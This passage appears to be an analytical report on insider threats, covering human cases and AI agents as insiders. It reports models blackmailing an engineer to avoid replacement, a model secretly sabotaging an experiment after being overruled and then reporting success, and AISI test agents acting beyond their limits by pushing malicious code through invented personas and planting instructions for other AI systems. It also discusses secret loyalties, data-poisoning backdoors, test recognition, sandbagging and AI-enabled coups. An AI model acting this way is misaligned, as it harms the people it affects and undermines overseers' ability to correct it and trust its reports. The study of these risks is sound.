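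Requiring several signs together reduces false alarms, but not enough to identify a culprit. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, two of whom will become thieves. Among the rest, one in five has a relevant predisposition, one in five is under serious stress and one in five has behaved worryingly. If these signs are independent, about 40 innocent people will show all three. If each future thief has an 80 per cent chance of showing each sign, the chance of showing all three is about half. The company would expect to flag about 40 innocent people and one thief, and to miss the other thief.

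In practice, the signs are correlated, because stress makes people behave worse. If half of the innocent people with both a predisposition and serious stress behaved worryingly, the company would flag about 100 of them.

Martin and Mercer report that practitioners are still struggling to find valid predictors. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk. The critical path model is therefore a poor basis for accusing anyone, but a reasonable guide to offering help. Talking to someone about money troubles, or giving their grievance a fair hearing, does little harm if they were never going to steal anything. The model is of little use against a planted insider, who may have no grievance and has good reason to behave perfectly.

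### What the standard measures assume about people

The US government expanded its insider-threat programmes after the soldier Chelsea Manning sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), agencies with classified information must meet 26 minimum standards, which include training staff, monitoring their network activity and analysing information from different departments together. Combining information matters because personnel staff may know about a grievance while only IT staff know about an unusual download.

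Martin and Mercer divide protection into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as good management. Each common measure depends on an assumption about how people behave.

| Measure | What it involves | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checking identity, criminal record, debts and contacts | A person's past predicts their conduct | The person changes after joining, or has a well-prepared false history |
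| Least privilege | Giving each person only the access their job requires | Managers know what each job requires | Old permissions accumulate as people change jobs |
| Separation of duties | Dividing a sensitive task among several people | They will not conspire | Friends or recruits of the same foreign service hold the different roles |
| Two-person rule | Requiring two authorised people to act together | The second person understands the action and will object | The second approves without looking, or someone coerces both |
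| Monitoring | Recording activity and looking for unusual behaviour | Harmful work looks different from ordinary work, and someone checks | The insider's normal job involves copying large files |
| Deterrence | Making punishment seem likely | People weigh the consequences | The insider is careless, coerced or willing to go to prison |
| Removal of access | Closing accounts when someone leaves or becomes a danger | The organisation notices in time | The person copied the files earlier or remembers what matters |

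Martin and Mercer note that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, exploited his access to computer systems and then widened it, despite nominal limits on that access.

The gang in the Belfast robbery defeated a version of the two-person rule by coercing both of the officials needed to open the vault. How well the rule works also depends on who chooses the second person. Suppose one employee in 200 would help with a theft. If a computer assigns the second approver at random, a thief has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting a willing one. If the thief can choose among 20 colleagues, the chance that at least one would agree is nearly 10 per cent, though the thief would still have to find that person without alerting the rest.

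Removing access can also provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. Warning an angry administrator of his dismissal a week in advance gives him time to act, and marching him out in front of his colleagues may give him a motive. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA's September 2026 revision added guidance on such "adverse" departures. The revision also covers hybrid work, which gives employers less control over physical and digital access.

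### The nuclear sector

Nuclear facilities have some of the most developed defences against insiders, because a few kilograms of missing material could contribute to a bomb. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists access, authority and knowledge as insiders' three advantages over outsiders. It recommends preventive measures to reduce the number of potential insiders and their opportunities, and protective measures to detect, delay and respond to hostile acts.

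In the United States, staff with access to certain nuclear materials undergo yearly medical and psychological assessments, random drug tests and reviews by their supervisors. Sites also keep accounts of their material, search people at exits and use the two-person rule in sensitive areas. If vetting misses a thief, the accounts or the exit search may still reveal the theft.

These defences have sometimes failed. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the losses stayed within what the plant considered normal. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with neighbours suspected of stealing batteries. In 2014, someone drained the lubricant from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, causing damage estimated at $100 million to $200 million. Investigators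 have never publicly identified the culprit.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw ten lessons from cases like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers against assuming that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will report warning signs, that staff follow security rules or that insiders never conspire. In 1984, for example, two bodyguards of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi killed her together, after she had overruled advice to move Sikh guards elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan also find that insiders carried out or assisted nearly all thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

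The guide uses cases chosen to illustrate failures, so it cannot show how often the standard measures succeed. Its main practical lesson is still persuasive: an organisation should assume that any single measure will fail, and test whether staff actually apply the rules.

AI companies can adopt much of what nuclear sites do to guard against insiders. However, they can't detect stolen model weights by checking for missing stock, as a plant can by weighing its uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place. They have to detect the copying itself or prevent large files from leaving the company. Nuclear sites can also restrict sensitive work to a few rooms and a few people. AI researchers normally share code and results widely, and such strict limits would slow their work, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid them.

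### Theft: the Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 1,000 over the next year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to build AI supercomputers, but did not include model weights. According to US prosecutors, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company during this period and then founded another, without telling Google about either.

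Google's controls did not detect the copying for more than a year, partly because Ding first moved the material into a different program. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as though he was in the office. When Google noticed further uploads in December 2023, Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Within days he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and later that month he resigned. Google learned only afterwards that he had presented himself to investors there as the head of a start-up.

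Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 years for each count of espionage.

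Vetting Ding when he was hired would probably not have stopped him, since there is no public evidence that he planned the thefts before he joined Google. Least privilege, which limits employees to the files their jobs require, might have. His lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. The jury rejected the argument, but such broad access made the files hard to protect.

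Other engineers have faced similar accusations. In August 2025, the AI developer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing processor trade secrets from Google and other companies and transferring some of the files to Iran. Both cases are allegations, which are weaker evidence than a conviction.

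These cases concern documents and designs. RAND discusses two leaks of model weights, and in both the suspects were outside the developer. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers before the weights appeared online, and Mistral blamed an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer. CISA would call such people third-party insiders, and vetting a developer's own staff would not have stopped them.

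### Misuse of internal models

An employee can do harm with a model without copying anything, and an unreleased or unfiltered model is more dangerous than the public product. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many people can query each sensitive model, how many can train it further and how many can access its weights. They also want companies to report how many staff can use versions with reduced safety filters, and whether the normal versions refuse clearly harmful requests from employees.

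Such numbers would make least privilege easier to check. If 600 people could use an unfiltered model and only 20 were testing its dangerous abilities, a regulator could ask why the other 580 needed access. Companies could also limit request rates, require two people to approve sensitive operations, and let staff confidentially report attempts to coerce them.

Delaney and colleagues recommend submitting this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing the details of the defences would help an insider avoid them. The public then has to rely on the regulator's judgement. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats, but having a policy does not show that it would stop a determined employee. Delaney and colleagues believe that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk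 from foreign agents.

### Tampering and secret loyalties

An insider may prefer to change a model and leave it in place, so that customers use it without knowing it has been altered. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "AI integrity" for protection against such changes. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

The crudest form of subversion is a general political bias, which testers can find by asking many questions on sensitive subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers the backdoor. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for government customers.

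A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve one person or group. A model with the most sophisticated form of secret loyalty would look for ways to advance that person's or group's interests across many situations, without waiting for a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat, though they think current models lack the intelligence and awareness to scheme reliably on someone's behalf.

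Outsiders can try to tamper with a model by publishing harmful text that a developer may later collect for training. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment is weak evidence about complex loyalties.

An insider has a better chance than an outsider of poisoning a model's training data, because the later stages of training mostly use private data and an employee may be able to read the filters that the harmful examples have to get past. In another experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to remove poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Junior engineers may be better placed than executives to tamper directly, since they handle the data and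 training systems every day.

A company can make tampering harder by keeping tamper-proof records of who changed the training data and requiring a second person to approve each change. It can also give each saved version of the model a digital fingerprint, which would reveal if someone had swapped the weights. The fingerprint cannot detect a hidden loyalty introduced through approved training, because the official weights already contain it. Outside auditors can test the finished model, but they might miss a loyalty that only a rare trigger activates.

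The law may also be a weaker deterrent to subverting a model than to theft. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Economic Espionage Act when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, they point to the main US computer-crime law, but they know of no case that tests whether it covers an employee who subverts a model using authorised access.

### Leaders who control the model

Most defences against insiders assume that senior managers want them to work. Banerjee and Aarne single out "executive insiders", who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people reviewing their conduct. They cite frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. None of those companies tried to seize political power, but Volkswagen's deception is still a useful precedent because it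 lasted for years inside a large company until outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some attempts have failed because too few did. In Moscow in 1991, for example, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might no longer need their cooperation.

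Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** A government or company might openly build AI systems that obey the person at the top, even when the orders are illegal. A head of state with military robots of this kind could use them against opponents.
- **Secret loyalties.** A developer's chief executive might have a model trained to serve him covertly. If armed forces and ministries then adopted the model, he would have hidden influence over all of them. The model could also pass the loyalty on if it helped to train its successors.
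- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. They could use it before others had time to respond.

These factors can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access could use AI to install a secret loyalty, so fewer employees would have to know about it.

Some objections concern whether the necessary conditions will ever exist. An AI company has no army, so an executive would need governments to hand over control of weapons or vital services, or would have to build physical power without being stopped. Rival companies with similar models could also help expose or resist him. The objection about rivals is strongest against exclusive access and weaker against secret loyalties, because a hidden loyalty in a widely used product could matter even if competitors' products were just as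 good.

Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup. But whoever controls training may be able to remove the refusal, so someone outside that person's control has to check it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against illegitimate uses of AI, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. Sharing them too widely would make misuse by outsiders easier, so measures against a dangerous leader can conflict with measures against terrorists or criminals.

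The argument is largely conceptual, since nobody has used AI to seize a state in this way. It justifies taking precautions but provides little basis for estimating how likely anyone is to try.

### Can someone who sets the rules be an insider threat?

Whether someone counts as an insider threat depends on whom the definition protects and who decides what is authorised. INSA (2015), a US association of intelligence agencies and contractors, proposed a definition based on acts "in contravention of law" or policy. A chief executive can rewrite company policy, but not the law. The table applies this and other definitions to an executive acting secretly, a whole leadership acting together, and an employee who lawfully reports a danger to a regulator.

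| Definition | Executive who secretly makes a model loyal to himself | Leadership that agrees to use its model to seize power | Employee who lawfully reports a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPSA before 2023: exploits access for unauthorised purposes | Yes, if the board has not approved | Doubtful, since the leaders give the authorisation | Doubtful, since the law permits the report but the company may not |
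| NPSA since 2023: intends or is likely to harm the organisation | Yes, if the company would suffer | Only if the company would suffer | Possibly, since the report may cost the company money |
| INSA: breaks law or policy | Yes, in most cases | Only if they break the law | Possibly, if company policy forbids the report |
| Martin and Mercer: betrays trust | Yes | Yes, if the public counts as having trusted them | Depends on whose trust matters |

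An executive who acts alone fits every definition fairly well, because he deceives his own company. Company leaders who act together are harder to classify, because their plan might make the company richer and more powerful, at least for a time. In that case, a definition that covers only harm to the organisation would miss the people with the greatest access to its models. For AI developers, an adequate definition has to include serious harm to the public, even when the company benefits.

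The usual measures also need changing, because a two-person rule is weak if the first person can dismiss the second, and monitoring is weak if the logs go to the executive whose actions they record. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict even the chief executive. This would work best if some approvals and logs were controlled by people the chief executive could not dismiss, such as independent directors, outside auditors or a regulator. Those people would need enough technical knowledge to notice a problem, and they could also be deceived or recruited.

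### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower uses inside knowledge to expose wrongdoing or danger, and may seriously damage an employer's reputation and profits. To a security team, the early stages of whistleblowing can look like theft, because the person opens unfamiliar documents, copies some of them and contacts someone outside the organisation.

US government policy legally separates whistleblowing from insider threats. The 2011 executive order in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) forbids the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The task force also advises agencies to include whistleblower-protection officials when they design a programme. However, software that searches for unusual copying cannot determine whether a later disclosure will be lawful, so agencies need people to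 make that judgement, and they need limits on what managers can learn.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes Snowden and Manning among its examples of insiders, and notes that official definitions cover people who believe their actions are right. Public opinion often differs from these definitions, and many of Snowden's supporters consider him a whistleblower. A person can break the law, damage security and reveal a real abuse at once, so an assessor should record the harm and the motive separately.

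AI companies have already had disputes of this kind. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said that the document in question was harmless and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security against foreign spies. OpenAI said that it did not dismiss him for those warnings. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, but the dispute shows how a company might use an insider-threat programme against a critic, or how an employee who had broken the rules might claim to be a critic.

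California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not protect someone who publishes model weights to make a point. Protecting whistleblowers also improves security, because if a chief executive were installing a secret loyalty in a model, the engineers asked to help might be the only other people who knew.

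## AI agents as insiders

Employers now give AI agents accounts and permissions that only staff used to have. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should therefore treat these agents as insider risks. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Their June 2026 memo makes an argument in four steps:

1. An insider risk requires authorised access and an act that could do damage, but not malice.
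2. AI models now have authorised access to sensitive systems.
3. Tests show that models can carry out damaging acts.
4. Models are therefore insider risks, but officials wrote most of the rules on insiders with people in mind.

They conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff, and may even be greater, since agencies already have programmes to catch human insiders.

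### Authorised access without malice

The first premise follows the official definitions of an insider threat, which include careless staff as well as traitors. A model that mistakenly sends a secret file to the wrong address therefore qualifies. A faulty backup program that deletes a ministry's records also qualifies, but nobody would run an insider-threat programme for backup software. An agent is more like an employee than backup software is, because it chooses its own steps towards a goal and its operator cannot list in advance everything it might do.

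Pistillo and colleagues call for screening and monitoring models, as agencies do with cleared staff. Their case is much stronger if models sometimes act against their operators' wishes. Mistakes alone would mainly show that models need the usual precautions for unreliable software.

The evidence that AI systems have insider access is good, though some of it is indirect. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users, and that agents built there may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Models also run on classified networks. The number of users doesn't measure what the models can access, however. Even on a classified network, a chatbot that sees only what people paste into it has less access than a junior clerk, while an agent that works through an officer's account may be able to read and change whatever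 the officer can.

An agent that is an insider in one organisation can also harm another as an outsider. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicines in June 2026 and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, including non-public files. Whoever ran the agent had authorised its work.

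### The 2025 blackmail tests

The best-known evidence that models might misuse their access comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of "agentic misalignment", which occurs when a model working as an agent pursues its own aim against its instructions. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the model received information that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers left the model no real options except accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail.

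Anthropic found that, in at least some cases, models from every developer turned to harmful insider behaviour when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. Some leaked sensitive information to competitors. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 95 per cent of the time, according to a chart that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces.

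These rates describe how models respond to a dilemma that researchers designed to provoke them. In a real office, an agent could usually object, ask someone else or do nothing. If only one deployment in 100,000 presented a dilemma as stark as the one in the test, a model that responded with blackmail 96 per cent of the time would still attempt it about 96 times across ten million deployments. Nobody knows how often such dilemmas really occur, so the study cannot be used to estimate the risk.

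A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In safety documentation that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real emergency. A model that spots a test might behave unusually well because someone is watching, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and play the villain.

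The study establishes that safety training in 2025 did not reliably prevent blackmail. An employer who gave one of these models access to private correspondence could not assume that the model would never use it against someone.

### Newer models and newer scenarios

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the same test, never resorting to blackmail. In a longer account, Anthropic describes one kind of training that reduced the blackmail rate to zero, using a small set of conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas. None of these conversations involved an agent using tools, which is some evidence that the model learned something more general than "do not blackmail engineers".

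But the run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, whose results Anthropic had said it did not trust. A score of zero could mean that a model behaves better, that it is better at recognizing the test, or both.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new scenarios in which models misbehave instead of relying on the old test. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and had another AI model classify the transcripts. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader has overruled it. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported an ordinary success. The model admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

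The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which each model interfered with the experiment without permission.

| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered but told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 each |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 each |
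| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that halts an experiment and says so has exceeded its authority, but the team can restart the work and restrict the agent. If the agent instead makes a secret change, the team might release a model without knowing that the experiment had failed. The open halts in the right-hand column are therefore evidence that agents don't reliably obey, while the secret changes in the middle column are closer to what a security officer would call sabotage.

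Most of the models never interfered secretly in 20 runs each, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. The scenario may also expose some models' weaknesses more than others', since Lynch and colleagues developed it partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn against using the results to rank models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs, far more often than the output of any model from another developer. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether suspicion of a test affected its behaviour.

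Making agents more obedient would not solve the problem, as another scenario shows. An agent works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading notice and, at the founder's request, removed the payment from a record. It refused only when he asked it to invent the board's approval. In another run, the same model passed information from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Training the model to obey would make the first failure more likely, and training it to protect other people might encourage the second.

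All these cases are fictional. Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case, in which a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to press him to reverse the decision.

### The AISI incident

A more serious real case occurred in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on a hacking challenge in simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations.

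| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. Agents also sent messages and harmful files to strangers, and left instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on someone being alert.

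The actions lasted from 25 July to 28 July 2026, when security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. They contained the incident within about an hour. The test had no dedicated monitoring of the agents as they worked.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the public could not have used the models in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the agents the false impression that they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

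These conditions do not fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A human security tester who tricked a stranger into running harmful code would be at fault even if nobody had forbidden it.

The figures are still a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts left behind by earlier ones, so the nine runs with Mythos 5 are not independent failures. AISI also cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

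Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to make the models look powerful. That seems unlikely, because AISI does not sell the models and, in its report, blames its own test design for part of the problem. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules. An outside review would resolve more of the doubt, and AISI planned to arrange one with METR.

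The agents had permission to use AISI's systems and internet connection, but they were not insiders in the usual sense because they harmed or tried to harm outsiders and did not attack AISI. The incident might not count as an insider threat under a definition that covers only damage to the organisation itself.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". In folk tales, a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The term fits AISI's explanation that the agents were trying to finish their assigned task. A security team that looked only for disloyalty or a grievance would have missed the danger, which came from a hard task, a persistent agent and too few limits.

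### Rules written for "a person"

The fourth premise is largely correct about American law. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2017 defence statute and a Department of Defense instruction that refer to "a person", and contractor rules that define an insider as one of the contractor's "personnel". They acknowledge that not every framework uses this wording.

The security company Trellix surveyed 600 heads of information security and found that 78 per cent already counted AI agents and other automated accounts as part of insider risk, according to Help Net Security. But 68 per cent thought their policies did not address AI risks very well, so including agents in insider risk had not necessarily improved protection.

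Respondents to the Trellix survey attributed, on average, 28 per cent of insider incidents to AI or other autonomous systems, 43 per cent to careless people and 29 per cent to malicious people. Trellix has a commercial interest in the subject, and the survey does not show how serious the incidents were. The figure for AI may also combine malfunctions with deliberate misuse of agents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, counts "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" among insider threats. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the company. The definition depends on what a model does, so nobody has to prove what it intended. But the code binds only the developers that have signed it, and would not require a ministry to monitor the agents that the ministry uses.

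### What "indistinguishable" can mean

Pistillo and colleagues are right that the risks are hard to tell apart by the damage they do, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it. Their claim is much weaker if it means that the risks have the same causes or call for the same defences.

Martin and Mercer list several differences between AI and human insiders. AI systems have little ability to act on physical objects, so most of them could not drain a turbine's lubricant by hand. It is unclear whether anyone can meaningfully hold an AI accountable and, if not, who should answer for its actions. Security staff can draw on a century of research into human behaviour but have nothing comparable for AI. However, testers can run a great many trials on a model very quickly.

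Even the remedies Pistillo and colleagues recommend depend on these differences between AI agents and human employees. They want agencies to test models adversarially in realistic versions of the jobs the models will do. An agency can put a model through 20 staged temptations and erase its memory after each one, which no employer could do with a recruit.

### Intent, outside influence and betrayal

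Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust, and suggest that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". By trust, they mean a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good behaviour. An organisation can trust software in this sense, just as a climber can trust a rope. But a rope that snaps has not betrayed the climber, because betrayal seems to require that the trusted party knew what others expected and did something else.

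For a human insider, intent means knowing that an act is illicit and potentially harmful and doing it anyway. Martin and Mercer suggest that a language model's nearest equivalent may lie in its design or its instructions, for instance if someone tells it to deceive. The model's goal may also implicitly require deception, or deception may emerge unexpectedly.

In one experiment, a model acting as a share trader received an inside tip, used it although management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the real reason from its manager. One interpretation is that the model was pursuing its stated goal of making money and failed to infer, as most people would, that it should do what management wanted. This explanation is plausible for the trade but less convincing for the cover-up.

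Martin and Mercer doubt that language models can intend to deceive, because the models lack consciousness and self-awareness in the human sense. Yet they also apply the idea of covertness to AI insiders, and write that acting covertly implies some deception, which in turn implies some intent. These positions are hard to reconcile. An assessor can avoid the difficulty by testing whether the system's conduct depends on information about who might find out, a practical test like the one Shah and colleagues apply to an AI's knowledge.

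The sabotage in the fictional laboratory is evidence of such dependence. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the experiment openly would alert the team, and that it should therefore intervene "subtly". Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning cautiously, since it may not reflect what produced the model's behaviour. A security team does not need to settle that question. If an agent hides actions it could report, the team cannot rely on its reports, whether or not the agent has anything like a human intention.

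The idea of outside influence carries over more easily from human insiders to AI. A foreign intelligence service may bribe or threaten an employee, or manipulate a model through its training or the material it reads. Martin and Mercer also ask when the insider turned. A model might already have a harmful tendency when it is deployed, like a planted spy, or develop one after exposure to new data. Well-meaning developers can also cause a model to go wrong by repeatedly editing its standing instructions, which has no close parallel among human spies.

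### Four explanations for one log entry

Suppose a company's log shows that an agent opened a confidential customer file at night and sent it to an outside address. The agent was using an employee's account, so the log gives the employee's name. There are at least four possible explanations.

| What happened | Who wanted the file sent | Where to look for evidence | Who or what is the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
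| The agent obeyed a malicious user | The employee | The employee's instructions to the agent | The employee |
| Planted instructions hijacked the agent | An outsider | The emails, documents and web pages the agent had read | Nobody meant harm inside the company |
| The agent had a secret loyalty | Whoever put the loyalty into the model, or whoever it serves | Training records and tests of the model itself | The model, and perhaps someone at its developer |
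| The agent acted on its own | No person | The agent's task, circumstances and earlier behaviour | The model |

A wrong diagnosis can cause further harm. The company might dismiss an innocent employee when the real cause was instructions an outsider had hidden in an email. If it wrongly blamed the model, a guilty employee could keep his job and try again with another model. Replacing the model would remove a secret loyalty unique to it, but would do little about planted instructions that could also work on its successor.

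Investigators can replay an incident involving an AI agent, which they can't do with a person. They can give a fresh copy of the agent the same task in an isolated system and change one thing at a time. If it stops sending the file when they remove a particular email, that email probably contained the cause. If it stops when they remove the employee's instructions, the employee becomes a suspect, though the agent may have misread an innocent instruction. If several unrelated models send the file under the same conditions, a secret loyalty in the original agent becomes a less likely explanation.

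Replays can also mislead. A model's behaviour varies by chance, so investigators need to run each replay many times. A secret loyalty might not show if the replay lacks its trigger, and the model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Replays also require a record of the agent's instructions and everything it read, and an ordinary log of opened files does not include these.

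The four explanations can overlap. AISI's agents left instructions for other AI systems to find. If another company's agent had followed them, AISI's agents would have been acting on their own, while the other company's agent would have been hijacked. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 obeyed a dishonest user in one run and acted against him in another. A company that recorded both as "AI incidents" would learn little about how to prevent either.

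### Means, motive and opportunity for people and models

Delaney and colleagues ask the same three questions about a rogue employee and a rogue model. Both could sabotage a company's AI research, copy its model weights or use a powerful model to cause a catastrophe directly. A developer needs different evidence in each case.

| Factor | Employee or contractor | Model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
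| Means | The person's skills and resources, plus the help that internal models give beyond public ones | Skill at programming, AI research, hacking and persuasion, and the ability to recognise tests or hide its reasoning |
| Motive | Background checks, past security violations and the number of people flagged as a concern | Behaviour when apparently unwatched, cheating on tasks, signs of deception inside the model and past misbehaviour |
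| Opportunity | Who can question, retrain or copy each model, and which actions need several people's approval | Which systems the model can change, how much of its code goes into use unreviewed and how often monitors catch bad behaviour |

The framework leaves out unintentional errors, such as a model writing faulty code because the task is too hard for it. It is therefore narrower than Pistillo and colleagues' argument, which includes accidental leaks. A developer using the framework would still have to assess accidents separately.

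An argument from lack of means holds that a model could not do the harm even if nothing stopped it. METR relied partly on this argument when it assessed GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Delaney and colleagues, METR considered some sabotage tests unnecessary because the model's abilities as an agent were too limited. Even if such an argument is sound when made, it may not hold for the next model. In March 2026, for example, a developer could have pointed out that no model had completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but one did in April.

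Tests may also understate a model's means. A model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or gain abilities after testing, when the developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. New abilities matter in both columns of the table, since a model that is better at hacking is more dangerous on its own and more useful to a malicious employee.

The effect on the overall risk can be large. In an invented example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has the means to sabotage its developer's research. If it has the means, there is a 2 per cent chance that it also has the motive, and if it has both, a 10 per cent chance that it gets the opportunity. The chance of all three is:

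0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1 in 10,000

If the next model certainly has the means and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 1 in 500. Better hacking skills might also let the model find gaps in the company's controls. If that doubled its chance of an opportunity, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 250.

Estimates of motive also become less reliable as models become more capable. Delaney and colleagues count the ability to recognise tests among a model's means, and a model with this ability may behave well only when it detects a test. Haiku 4.5 illustrates this difficulty. If safety arguments come to depend mainly on motive, as Delaney and colleagues expect, developers will have to rely most on the evidence that becomes hardest to interpret as models improve.

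They recommend that developers provide evidence on all three factors, so that the argument still holds if one fails. If any factor worsens, the developer should revise its case for using the model internally and send the new version to the regulator within 14 days. One test they suggest is to train a model to attempt sabotage and see whether the company's monitoring catches it. This measures opportunity directly, without anyone having to guess whether an ordinary model would attempt sabotage.

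## Many copies of one AI, and which insider-threat measures still work

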